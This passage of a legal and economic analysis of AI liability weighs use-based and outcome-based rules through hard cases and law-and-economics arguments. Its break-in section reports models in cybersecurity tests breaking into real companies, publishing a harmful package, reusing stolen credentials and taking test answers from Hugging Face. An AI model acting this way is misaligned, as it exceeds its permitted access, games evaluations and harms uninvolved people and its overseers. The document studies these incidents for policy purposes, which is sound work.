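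Williams and colleagues discuss three ways for governments to assign responsibility in such a chain: regulating the people who modify models, making original developers guard against modifications, or relying on tort law and voluntary guidance. They recommend that governments issue guidance in any case, place such duties on original developers as part of any law that regulates them, and regulate modifiers if enough harm still occurs. Original developers would have to consider what altered versions of their models could do, and might leave a margin for this in their safety assessments. Many other possible duties, such as monitoring customers' fine-tuning and cutting off those who abuse it, are impractical for open models.

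The rules for modifiers would apply to anyone who knowingly made a significant change to a regulated model's safeguards, or who had other reasons to believe that a change could create an unacceptable risk. They would have to register with an authority and show that the risk was acceptable. The fraudster would not register, but an authority could punish him for that without finding a victim. The rules would be less effective against careless firms. If the software firm that built the debt collector's voice agent weakened the model's safeguards by accident, the rules would cover it only if it had some other reason to suspect a risk.

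### Break-ins during security tests

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped a closed environment and got into Hugging Face's systems. According to Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026), the models were asked to score well on a test of hacking skills, and they took the answers from Hugging Face. On 30 July, Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) after reviewing 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model might have reached the internet.

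In each of Anthropic's incidents, the model's task was to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions described the exercise as a simulation without internet access, but did not limit where the model could look. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the firm that built the exercises, knew that a configuration error had left the internet connection open. The models ran without the security filters that Anthropic adds to its released products, because the aim was to measure their full abilities.

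Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that happened to share a name with the fictional target, and accessed several hundred rows of its data. Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that 15 real systems ran within about an hour, then used credentials from one of them to get into a security firm's database. An unreleased research model broke into an unrelated company and stopped after its written reasoning identified the company as real. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. A search of about 481 million records found no others as severe.

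Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, which had treated real systems as part of the exercise. In September it revised this explanation, concluding that the models' reasoning had been biased towards treating the internet as simulated and that they had behaved recklessly. When researchers re-ran Mythos 5 from points in the original record and gave it clearer signs that its surroundings were real, its behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. The revision matters legally because a victim could now criticise the models' training and testing as well as the faulty connection.

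No list of forbidden purposes covers these incidents, because every person involved had a lawful purpose. Anthropic wanted to measure a dangerous ability, and Irregular wanted to supply a realistic exercise. Adding hacking to the list would not help, because nobody set out to hack outsiders with Claude. To cover the incidents, a legislature would have to ban the exercises themselves, and developers would then know less about what their models can do. The same gap exists outside laboratories, because a list of banned uses will never include ordinary tasks like booking a fitness class. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) mentions an Australian who asked his AI agent to get him into a full class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer.

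The test of assistance also fails, because no person committed the break-ins. According to Pinsent Masons, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, has said that AI has no legal personality in English law. An English court therefore could not treat the model as a burglar and its developer as an accomplice.

Prosecutors might try to treat the developer as the intruder. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) argue in *AI Gone Rogue* that a company that disables safeguards and leaves a route to the internet could be liable under the reckless-damage clause of America's Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. But that clause requires a person to enter a computer intentionally without authorisation, and recklessness is enough only for the resulting damage. They rely partly on a 1991 decision upholding the conviction of Robert Morris, who released a self-copying program. Morris meant his program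 to enter other people's computers, whereas nobody at Anthropic meant Claude to enter these. No court has yet ruled on an AI intruder. According to Mishcon de Reya, British law has a similar gap because its basic offence of unauthorised access also requires intent.

The release bans would not have applied either. The damage was far below their thresholds, and SB 1047 expressly allowed developers to use a dangerous model for training and evaluation. The victim companies could not claim under the European product liability directive, because only individuals can. American product law also fits poorly, since Anthropic was using the models internally and had not sold the victims anything. An export-style test would probably excuse Anthropic and Irregular, because neither knew of the connection or deliberately avoided finding out, even though the test records would have revealed it.

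The safeguards test would work best if a legislature extended it to break-ins and testing. An authority would have to show that the result was foreseeable and reproducible and that adequate safeguards were missing. In Anthropic's later simulations, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30%. Filters that Anthropic had built for one released model would have blocked the three main incidents. Anthropic had deliberately left such filters off and relied on the environment being closed. Because it had not properly checked that the environment was closed, its ignorance of the open connection would not be an excuse.

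The same evidence would support an ordinary negligence claim, which is the victims' best option under existing law. Anthropic itself listed precautions that could have prevented the break-ins or made them less likely, such as checking every internet connection beforehand and watching the records in real time. These precautions cost little compared with the possible damage, as Learned Hand's formula requires. Before July, a developer could have argued that nobody expected such an incident, but that argument gets weaker with each new case, as Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* observes. AB 316, a recent California law, also stops defendants from escaping liability by blaming the AI.

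Ramakrishnan would go further and let a jury find a developer negligent, without more evidence of carelessness, if its model behaves much as a human criminal would. Ramakrishnan would also extend the duty of care to financial losses a model causes this way, which would matter to companies that paid to repair their systems. The law professor Anat Lior told Axios that a court can similarly infer fault, without examining the software, when a driverless car runs a red light.

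Victims also have to find out about an incident before they can bring a claim. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, argue that the incident at Hugging Face shows a need for better rules on sharing information. Without a duty to report, victims may have to rely on the defendant to tell them.

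### An assault planned with several chatbots

Suppose a man wants to find a woman who moved away to escape him. He asks one company's chatbot about the scenery in an old photograph, a second about bus routes and a third about sports clubs, and he has a fourth write a friendly message to a receptionist. After a month and twelve such requests, three to each company, he finds her and breaks her arm.

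Each request was lawful, and many people make similar ones for innocent reasons. To see how little each company could have known, suppose that one user in a million has such a plan, and that each of the man's requests is five times as common among these users as among everybody else. If the requests are independent, the odds that a user who has made *n* of them has such a plan are about:

5ⁿ / 1,000,000

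A company that had seen three of the requests would put the odds that the man was dangerous at about one in 8,000. Blocking everyone whose requests looked like his would block thousands of innocent people for each dangerous one. Someone who had seen all twelve requests would put the odds at about 244 to one that he was dangerous. Real requests are not fully independent, so the true figure would be lower, but the contrast would probably remain. The companies could have recognised the plan only by sharing their users' conversations. Williams and colleagues worry that even rules on a single developer could encourage widespread surveillance, and sharing conversations between companies would be much worse.

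The woman's injury is physical, so she avoids the problem that defeated the fraud victims' product claims. But she would have to show that one of the chatbots was defective, and a chatbot that correctly explains a bus timetable is working as it should. An American court would ask for a reasonable alternative design, but a chatbot that refused to discuss scenery or buses would be far less useful, and the man could have used a map instead.

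Causation is also an obstacle, because he could have replaced any of the four companies with a fifth. Ramakrishnan describes how American courts sometimes relax the proof of causation when the ordinary rule would leave a whole group of victims without a remedy. The best-known example is DES, a drug that harmed the daughters of women who took it in pregnancy. Years later the daughters could not tell whose pills their mothers had taken, and in 1980 California's Supreme Court let them sue the manufacturers for damages in proportion to market share. The DES manufacturers had all sold the same harmful drug, so the comparison seems to fit only in that both harms involve several suppliers. Courts also relax the proof most readily when there is strong evidence of negligence, and there is none against these companies.

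The companies are not accomplices because none of them knew what the man wanted, and a ban on unreasonable risk would not apply to one broken arm. Suppose instead that he had used the same method to make a poison that killed 150 people. New York's original text would have required a developer's activities to be a substantial factor in the deaths, and each company would argue that its three answers were a small part of the work. A safeguards test is weak here for a different reason. The harmful result never appears in any company's output, so no filter could recognise it.

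The knowledge test is the most promising, if the authorities can use notices as they do in export control. The woman might have told the police that the man was looking for her. If the police could send his name to chatbot companies, any company that kept helping him would then have the knowledge it had lacked. He could still open a new account with another email address. A system that let the police name people to be cut off from chatbots would also need strong protections against mistakes.

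### The answers side by side

In the table, "settled" means the answer follows from law already in force. "Inferred" means it depends on a law that never took effect, an analogy, or a point no court has decided. The table leaves out the crimes of fraud and assault, for which the two men are responsible anyway, and ordinary negligence claims.

| Test | Retrained model used for fraud | Break-ins during tests | Assault planned with several chatbots | Does ignorance excuse the developer? |
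|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on listed uses | The fraudster, probably (inferred) | Nobody (settled) | Nobody (settled) | Usually, unless it lacked safeguards against likely misuse |
| Ban on unreasonable risk | Nobody at this scale (inferred) | Nobody (inferred) | Nobody (inferred) | Not if the kind of harm was foreseeable |
| Product defect | Nobody (settled in Europe, usual in America) | Nobody (settled in Europe, inferred in America) | Nobody (inferred) | Not if the use was foreseeable |
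| Assistance with another's wrong | Anyone who knowingly helped, so not the developer (settled) | Nobody (inferred) | Nobody (settled) | Yes |
| Export-style knowledge test | Nobody (inferred) | Nobody (inferred) | A company that keeps helping him after a notice (inferred) | Yes, unless it ignored warning signs |
| Safeguards test | The fraudster, but probably not the developer (inferred) | Anthropic, and perhaps Irregular (inferred) | Nobody (inferred) | Not if the result was foreseeable |

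Every settled answer favours the developer. Only the safeguards test, in the second case, clearly makes a developer responsible on these facts, and a legislature would have to extend it first. Under all the tests, none of the four companies would be liable for the assault unless it had some warning. That seems right, because none of them did anything careless.

The rules fail for different reasons. A ban on listed uses and the test of assistance both require a person with a bad purpose, so neither works for the break-ins. Product liability and the release bans fail mainly because of the kind or size of the loss, whatever the developer did. Legislators could change that by rewriting a definition, as the AI LEAD Act would by covering financial injury. The knowledge test fails when the developer never deals with the wrongdoer, as is almost certain after an open-weight release. The safeguards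 test fails when each output is harmless or looks like a lawful one.

Several answers would be different if the facts changed slightly. If the company in the first case had advertised its model to scammers, its purpose would make it an accomplice, much as Grokster's marketing made it responsible for illegal copying. If the company had kept the model on its servers and ignored a report about the man's account, it could not claim ignorance under the knowledge test.

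In the second case, responsibility depends partly on who gave the model internet access. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported a separate incident on 4 August in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The institute had given the model that access deliberately. A tester that does this cannot blame a configuration error, so more of the responsibility would move from the developer to the tester.

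In the third case, the answer would change if the man gave the whole job to a single AI agent, which then sent the twelve questions to other companies' models. The agent's supplier would have the complete record, including the reason for the questions, so it could detect the plan without seeing anybody else's conversations. A court could reasonably call the agent defective if the supplier had built no safeguard against such requests.

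## Arguments for and against each kind of rule

In the three hard cases the victims would have recovered little or nothing from the developers, but that does not show that the developers should have paid. Economists who study law usually look for the arrangement that minimizes the total cost of accidents and of precautions against them. In the best-known version of this idea, *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should put the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, to give them a reason to avoid the next one.

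### The cheapest way to avoid a harm

The debt-collection agency could have checked identities before its voice agent called anyone's employer. The software firm could probably have done this more cheaply by building the check into the agent once for all its customers. The company that trained the model would have had to notice, among millions of conversations, that a debt call had reached the wrong woman's employer. Under Calabresi's principle, the software firm should pay for the harm because it could probably have prevented it most cheaply.

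If someone uses a chatbot's instructions to make a toxic gas, the model developer could probably have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. Shops that sell the ingredients cannot tell which buyers plan to poison someone, and a person willing to go to prison for murder will not be deterred by a claim for damages. The developer can train the model once to refuse such requests, and every product that uses the model benefits. The party that can prevent harm at the lowest cost differs from one harm to another, so a law that made one company pay for all the harm a general-purpose model causes would often pick the wrong company.

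A court may not be able to tell which precaution was cheapest. In a 1972 article, Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff proposed that courts look only for the party in the best position to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on the comparison. Even this is difficult when a model's uses are unknown, because the developer knows the model and the downstream firm knows the use, but neither knows both. For doubtful cases, Calabresi suggested putting the cost on the party that can most easily bargain with the others. A developer that sells access to its model has a contract with every customer, so it can charge risky customers more or require identity checks. The publisher of an open-weight model often cannot bargain with its users because it doesn't know who they are.

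Calabresi also described two ways of discouraging accidents. Society can charge people for the harm they cause and let them decide whether an activity is still worth it, as liability does, or it can decide collectively to forbid the activity, as a list of banned uses does. Charging people is the wrong approach if nobody would accept that paying gives them permission to continue. For example, a company should not be able to keep making sexual images of children as long as it compensates the victims. This is a good reason to have some use-based prohibitions however well the liability system works.

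### Settling the details in advance

Legislators also have to choose how much to decide beforehand. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguished rules from standards by when someone decides what the law requires. The legislature sets a rule, such as a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour, before anyone drives, while a court decides afterwards what a standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, requires.

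Under both rules and standards, somebody has to work out what people ought to do, and this costs money. Under a rule, the legislature does the work once, including for situations that may never occur. Under a standard, courts do it only for the cases that reach them, but every firm that wants to obey has to pay someone to predict what a court would decide. Rules are therefore cheaper for conduct that is common and similar each time, and standards are cheaper for conduct that is rare or varied.

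Suppose a legislature would have to spend $1 million on research to write a precise rule about using AI to read workers' moods, while a vague law would make each employer who wants to do this spend $1,000 on legal advice. If there are 10,000 such employers, the vague law costs them $10 million, so the precise rule is cheaper. If there are only 20, the vague law costs them $20,000, far less than the research. A general-purpose model has a few very common uses and an enormous number of rare ones, so precise rules are worth writing for only some of them.

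The choice between precise rules and standards is separate from the choice between uses and outcomes. Europe's ban on scraping faces for recognition databases is a precise rule about a use, while its ban on manipulation names a use but leaves courts to decide what harm is "significant". SB 1047's ban on unreasonable risk was a standard, but a legislature could write a precise rule aimed at the same outcome, such as a maximum rate at which a model may give usable nerve agent instructions in an official test. Governor Hochul's complaint that the RAISE Act lacked specificity was an objection to standards, and New York could have answered it by making the prohibition more precise instead of dropping it.

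Critics often say that rules cover too much or too little. Kaplow thought that many of them were comparing a simple rule with a complicated standard, although how detailed a law is and when its content is decided are separate choices. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow 2012) treats both choices as questions about the cost of information. On this view, a threshold of 10^26 operations misses dangerous small models because it is a single number, and a legislature could write a more detailed test in advance. But a detailed test requires information about models that nobody has built yet, so for AI the two choices are hard to separate in practice.

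### When a firm cannot pay for the harm

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, compared liability with safety regulation in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). He thought that the choice depended on four things:

| What matters | Which it favours | The case of a general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| The firm knows the risk better than the regulator | Liability | Usually true of the model's abilities, rarely of a particular use |
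| The harm could exceed what the firm can pay | Regulation | True of mass casualties, not of most ordinary injuries |
| The firm might escape a lawsuit | Regulation | Likely when victims cannot trace the harm, especially with open-weight models |
| Administration is expensive | Liability, because courts act only when harm occurs | Regulating a few large developers is cheap, while regulating every deployer is expensive |

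Limited assets can lead a firm to skip precautions that are worth taking. Suppose a precaution costs $3 million a year and cuts the annual chance of a $10 billion disaster from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. The expected harm falls from $10 million a year to $5 million, so the precaution is worth taking. But a firm with $1 billion in assets can't pay more than that, so its expected liability falls only from $1 million a year to $500,000, and it skips the precaution.

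If *C* is the cost of the precaution, *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the chances of disaster without and with it, *L* is the harm and *A* is the firm's assets, a firm under strict liability takes the precaution only if:

*C* < (*p*₀ − *p*₁) × the smaller of *L* and *A*

In this example, a firm under strict liability would need more than $6 billion for the precaution to be worthwhile. Under a negligence rule it would need only $3 billion, because a firm that takes reasonable care owes nothing, so the precaution would save its whole expected liability. Even a firm with $10 billion would skip the precaution under strict liability if it thought victims had less than a 60% chance of tracing the disaster to its model and winning in court. The richest developers could probably pay for a $10 billion disaster, but a start-up could not, and a bad pandemic can cost trillions.

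A regulator can order the firm to take the $3 million precaution, whatever its assets, but it has to know that the precaution exists and works, and the developer often knows this first. Shavell concluded that regulation and liability usually work best together. He also argued that a firm should not escape liability just for complying with regulations, because no firm would then do more than the regulator had thought of. The Illinois bill to shield developers would have allowed this kind of escape from liability, based on a safety protocol written by the company itself instead of a regulator's requirements.

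### Larger awards and compulsory insurance

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the American law professor Gabriel Weil proposed using liability to give AI developers the incentive they lack to prevent disasters. He would treat the training and release of advanced models as abnormally dangerous, like blasting with explosives, so that strict liability would apply. He would also require developers to carry liability insurance and let courts award punitive damages, beyond the victim's loss, when a small accident shows that an uninsurable disaster could have happened.

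In the example above, the firm could pay $1 billion of a $10 billion loss, leaving $9 billion that no court could collect. With a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster each year, that is $9 million a year in expected harm that the firm has no financial reason to prevent. Suppose the model also has a 2% chance each year of causing a small accident of the same kind. If a court adds $450 million in punitive damages whenever this happens, the firm expects to pay another $9 million a year. If the precaution halves the chance of small accidents as well as the chance of disaster, the firm saves an expected $4.5 million a year in punitive damages and $500,000 in ordinary liability. The total, $5 million, equals the precaution's value to society, and the firm takes the precaution.

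The calculation depends on small accidents happening before the disaster. It also fails if the precaution prevents only the disaster, because the firm would then face the same punitive damages with or without it. American courts mostly reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that awards of ten or more times the victim's compensation will rarely be constitutional. If the small accident caused $2 million in damage, Weil's award would be 225 times that. A legislature could change the requirement of malice or recklessness but not the constitutional limit, although courts applying that limit can consider the harm that was likely as well as the harm that occurred.

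Compulsory insurance can work even when the potential accident is large. A $10 billion policy would cost the firm at least $10 million a year, and about $5 million less if it took the precaution, so the firm would take it. But the insurer has to be willing to sell the policy, and able to check the precaution and estimate the odds without any history of such disasters. Ball (2025) writes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that in the 1980s American makers of vaccines and aircraft, and even day-care providers, could not afford liability insurance or could not get it at all, because the courts had become unpredictable. If insurers refused to cover AI developers, the duty to insure would become a ban on releasing models.

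### The case for regulating uses

The main argument for regulating uses is that the same ability can help or harm, depending on who has it and what they do with it. a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups, compares models to hammers. The law punishes people who attack others with hammers, but has no special rules for making hammers. The firm would profit from lighter rules on developers, but people without its investments make the same argument. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, wrote in a passage quoted by Willison (2024) that the creator of a model can't guarantee that it won't be used for harm, just as the developer of a word processor can't. He thought that if creators were liable, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams would make general-purpose tools.

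Rules on uses also let the people who understand a field regulate it. Howell (2026), in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, argues that managing the risks in every industry that applies AI matters as much as managing those of frontier models, and that developers should not have to do it alone. A banking supervisor, for example, already knows what a bad loan decision looks like. Wang and colleagues point out that a chatbot raises concerns about suitable material when it writes children's stories, and about invented facts and confidentiality when it drafts legal documents. These uses share only technical features of the model, such as its size, which are of little help in assessing either danger.

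Rules about technical features also encourage companies to switch techniques to avoid them. Wang and colleagues give the example of European legislation on genetically modified crops, which targeted plants altered with recombinant DNA. Seed producers turned instead to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations and may be at least as risky. A company could similarly change how it trains its models to stay below a computing threshold, but it cannot avoid a rule about hiring decisions by using a smaller model.

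Dhar and Sedoc (2026), in *The Solution to AI's Alignment Problem is Precise Guardrails*, argue that nobody can get hard guarantees of good behaviour from the technology itself. They want legislation and company self-monitoring to limit both the uses and the outcomes of AI systems. A rule on uses also works for an open-weight model that nobody can recall, because the authorities can still prosecute whoever misuses it.

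The hammer comparison is weaker than it looks, because hammer makers are already liable if the head flies off, and because a model can refuse a dangerous customer, unlike a hammer or a bag of fertiliser. The comparison works best for requests that look innocent, like the question about bus routes in the last hard case.

Use-based prohibitions also handle large-scale misuse poorly. Ball imagines AI agents that commit 10,000 successful frauds in a day. If the rules covered only uses, the police would have to pursue each fraud, and the developer whose model made the frauds possible might face no consequences. Ball considers it unjust to leave that whole burden to the government, and so to taxpayers, although he still wants to rely mainly on existing law.

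A use-based rule would not have prevented the summer's break-ins either. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) attributes them to inadequate testing procedures and calls for legal measures to make development itself safe.

Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation disputes the assumption, common among supporters of use rules, that these rules are less burdensome. In a passage quoted in Ball's post on Hyperdimensional, he argues that rules based on use or risk often end up covering far more than rules about a specific technology. A law on hiring software can burden every employer that buys it, while a law for the largest developers burdens only a few companies. France, Germany and Italy did not really address this burden when they argued in 2023 for regulating applications instead of models.

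Wang and colleagues would allow rules based on a model's technical properties only if rules about uses and consequences are demonstrably impractical for the risk, if the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and if the benefits outweigh the harms. Help with making pathogens might meet all three conditions. Biased hiring would fail the first, because regulators can already address it through rules about uses.

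### Tying a model to its purpose

A legislature could require each model to have a stated purpose and forbid all other uses, instead of listing forbidden uses. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier (2024) propose this in *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*. Under a similar principle in European data protection law, a company that collects personal data for one purpose may not freely use it for another. But that principle does not apply to anonymous data, and a trained model may contain nothing that identifies anyone.

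Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier give an example in which psychiatric patients volunteer recordings of their voices for research, and a university hospital trains a model that detects depression from speech. An insurance company then buys the model and runs it on people who phone its hotline. The patients never agreed to this, and the callers, who may face higher premiums, were not in the data. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier would let people train, use and transfer a model only for the purposes for which its training data was collected. Anyone who obtained the hospital's model could therefore use it only for medical research and treatment.

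Their enforcement system has several steps:

1. Whoever trains or reuses a model checks that its purpose is compatible with the purpose of the data.
2. They assess what else people could do with the model, including uses they do not intend.
3. If any of those uses is high-risk, they register the model in a public database.
4. If they want to publish a registered model openly, they wait for an authority's permission. The authority can instead make them keep the model on their own servers and give access only to people whose purpose fits.

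Article 5 of the AI Act permits every use it does not list. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier propose the reverse, so legislators would not have to foresee that an insurer might want to detect depression. Their proposal would also make the hospital consider secondary uses before it passes the model on, and the insurer could not claim that it did not know the registered purpose.

The proposal suits narrow models much better than general-purpose ones. A language model learns from text that millions of people wrote for many different reasons, so "the purposes for which the training data was collected" would forbid either nearly every use or none. A developer could register "answering questions and writing text" as the purpose and exclude nothing. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier say that the principle should cover powerful open-source models, and the permission step would affect those. But for a general-purpose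 model, that step would work as a licence to publish, without tying the model to a purpose.

Enforcement would also be difficult. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier themselves call the existing data protection principle "rather toothless", partly because companies decide on their own whether a new purpose is compatible with the old one. A public register would make breaches easier to spot, but an insurer can hide a model inside its pricing software.

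### The case for prohibiting harmful results

One argument for outcome rules is that uses are hard to list. A witness told Canadian parliamentarians that nobody can technically count all the end uses of a system like ChatGPT, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. He compared regulating such a model use by use to a losing game of whac-a-mole, at least for the more extreme risks.

Outcome rules also make use of what developers know. A developer that will have to pay for a harm has a reason to act on its own test results without waiting for a regulator to ask for them. It can also choose the cheapest way to prevent the harm, such as filtering the training data, training the model to refuse or turning away some customers. A regulator that prescribed one method might choose the wrong one, or one that is outdated a year later.

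But victims may be unable to prove their case, for example when a model raises an attack's chance of success without doubling it. The law also develops slowly. Ball points out that the vast majority of American tort cases end in dismissal or settlement, so they produce few findings of fact and almost no precedent. The case over Sewell Setzer's death ended that way. To learn what reasonable care means in 2027, a developer may have to wait for a court to rule on something that happened in 2025.

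Release bans are meant for harms that no damages award can repair, such as an epidemic, but they require an authority to judge the model before its release. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that testing a model's abilities before release cannot work as the basis for regulation, because the tester would have to anticipate every harmful task, tool and context, including tools that nobody has invented yet. It proposes continuous evaluation in the real world instead. Such evaluation would catch many new problems with a hosted model, but it would come too late for a model that people have already downloaded.

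Outcome rules can also make developers too cautious, because a developer pays for the harm but receives only part of the benefit. Suppose a chatbot's answers about medicine doses are worth $5 million a year to users, earn the developer $500,000 and lead to $1 million in injuries. Under strict liability, the developer loses money by answering and will block the questions, although the answers do $4 million more good than harm. The Teflon cases suggest that a supplier may leave a market even when it wins in court. A negligence rule largely avoids this problem if courts count the benefit to users and developers trust them to do so, because a developer that takes reasonable care owes nothing.

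### Private regulators instead of lawsuits

Ball objects both to rules that burden uses in advance and to lawsuits over misuse. He objects to use rules mainly because they add paperwork. He argues that requiring impact assessments from every business that deploys AI spreads the burden across the economy without defining responsible deployment. He would rather have each sector's regulator set measurable standards, with businesses' existing liability covering the rest.

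He thinks that liability for customers' misuse is the wrong tool for frontier developers. He sees AI as a platform like the telephone network or the electricity supply. Providers of those services may be liable for their own failures, such as a fire caused by badly maintained lines, but not for their customers' misuse. He imagines a world of apes in which someone discovers a spring whose water gives human intelligence, and doubts that the person who sells the water should be liable for everything the drinkers then do with their minds. Liability is limited to foreseeable harm, but because intelligence is behind all human action, he finds it hard to say what harm a developer could not foresee.

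He adds some practical objections. Victims sue whoever has the most money. The Chinese agent Manus, for example, came from a start-up and ran on models from Alibaba and Anthropic, and an American victim would probably sue Anthropic even if it bore little of the blame. Judges and juries without technical knowledge would write the first safety standards, in the order that accidents happened. Victims receive about half of the money awarded in tort litigation, compared with an estimated 85% under the federal programme for vaccine injuries. And because a developer could always have kept more control by hosting its model instead of releasing the weights, he expects courts to treat publishers of open-weight models as if they were strictly liable.

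The comparison with the telephone is weaker than Ball suggests. A model can write a fraudster's script or refuse to, whereas the phone company does not write the script, and most people would not want it to listen in. The seller of the spring water likewise cannot make it stop working for murderers. A negligence rule would make a developer pay only for harm that it could have prevented with reasonable care, not for everything that people do with intelligence. Even Ball's co-author Ramakrishnan rejects a blanket exemption for misuse. Ball's figures on cost and his point about expertise are harder to answer.

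Ball instead proposes a market in private regulators. A government commission would license several private bodies, which would write safety standards and audit developers every year. Developers could choose whether to join and which body to use. In exchange, a certified developer would have no tort liability for harm that other people cause by misusing its models, unless it had been reckless, grossly negligent or deceitful. It would remain liable for its own accidents. Ball's example is a model that escapes during testing and defrauds strangers, so the protection would probably not have covered the summer's break-ins.

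To stop developers from choosing the most lenient certifying body, the commission could revoke a careless body's licence, which would remove the protection from every developer it had certified. Developers would then have a reason to avoid bodies with a bad reputation. But revocation would also punish careful developers for the body's failure, so the commission might hesitate to use it against a body that certified most of the industry.

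Shavell's problem of limited assets affects this plan too. The firm with $1 billion expects to pay $1 million a year for the $10 billion risk, so protection from that liability is worth only $1 million a year to it. If the private regulator requires the $3 million precaution, the firm will join only if the shield saves it at least another $2 million a year in smaller claims, lawyers' fees and uncertainty. Most large developers would probably save that much, but companies would join mainly for protection from ordinary lawsuits, and much less for protection from liability for catastrophes.

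Under Ball's plan, a victim of misuse would lose her claim against a developer that had been merely careless. If the wrongdoer had no money or could not be identified, she would get nothing, because the plan has no equivalent of the vaccine fund Ball praises. A legislature could add such a fund and pay for it with fees from the certified developers.

In a proposal for the Carnegie Endowment (2025), Ball and Ramakrishnan compare regulating whole AI companies with how the United States regulates finance and insurance, where risky products also change quickly. Regulators would supervise a company's testing and internal use of its models as well as its releases.

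### A game between the developer and the specialist

Most of these arguments consider one company at a time, although a rule for the downstream firm can change what the model developer does. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) study this with game theory in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*. In their game, a developer builds a model with a certain level of safety, and a specialist then adapts it for one field and can make it safer. The two companies agree beforehand how to split the revenue, and each cares only about its own profit. A regulator can set a minimum level of safety for either or both.

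In the simplest version, revenue depends only on the safety of the final product. Let *b*₀ be the safety of the developer's model, *b*₁ that of the final product and *s* the developer's share of the revenue. With the simplest numbers, the profits are:

Developer: *s* × *b*₁ − *b*₀²

Specialist: (1 − *s*) × *b*₁ − (*b*₁ − *b*₀)²

Each company's cost rises with the square of the safety it adds, so each further step costs more than the last. If the companies split the revenue equally, the specialist stops adding safety when another small step would cost more than its half of the extra revenue, which happens at 0.25. The developer makes the same calculation and also adds 0.25, so the final product has a safety of 0.5.

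Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist, but not the developer, to reach 0.49. This looks harmless, since the product already does better. But the developer realises that the specialist must now reach 0.49 whatever it starts with. If the developer spends nothing on safety, the specialist does all the work, still makes a tiny profit and stays in business. The product ends up slightly less safe than it was without any law. The table shows how the two companies do under this rule and under two stricter ones, with an equal split throughout:

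| Minimum level of safety | Safety from the developer | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 for the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 1 for the specialist | 0.29 | 1 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.5 for the developer, 1 for the specialist | 0.5 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

With these numbers, any minimum for the specialist between 0.375 and 0.5 makes the product less safe. Laufer and colleagues prove that for any revenue split that gives each company a share, some weak minimum of this kind reduces safety. They also prove that such a minimum cannot reduce safety if it is at least as high as the level the companies would have reached without it. The researchers found the same pattern when they solved nearly 50,000 games by computer in a second version, where companies also invest in performance.

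With minimums for both companies, the product is twice as safe and both companies earn more than they did without a law. They could not reach this result by agreement, because the specialist moves last and would profit from doing less than it had promised, whereas a law makes its promise credible. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be one reason some companies ask for regulation.

The model leaves out much of what makes the real problem hard. It assumes that customers pay more for a safer product, which is plausible if the danger is bad advice to the customer, but few buyers will pay extra to protect a stranger from a voice agent. If the market provides almost no safety of that kind, a weak rule can't reduce it much. The model also assumes that the specialist can only add safety, although real fine-tuning can remove it, that the regulator can measure safety exactly, and that nobody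 breaks the rules. Finally, the developer in the model knows that the specialist must comply, while a real developer with thousands of customers does not know which laws apply to which of them. If only the customers using its product for hiring had to meet a minimum, the developer would have little reason to neglect safety for everyone.

The closest real law is the European rule on high-risk uses. It will put most of the requirements for a hiring tool on the firm that sells it, while the developer of an ordinary general-purpose model will mainly have to give that firm documentation. A developer might then spend less on reducing bias and leave the problem to the firms that sell hiring tools. By the logic of Laufer and colleagues' game, this would make hiring tools worse only if the law required less than careful firms already do, and it would matter most if a few developers supplied nearly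 all the tools. Laufer and colleagues used no data from real companies, so their result is a warning about weak requirements for downstream firms, not evidence that the European rules will have this effect.
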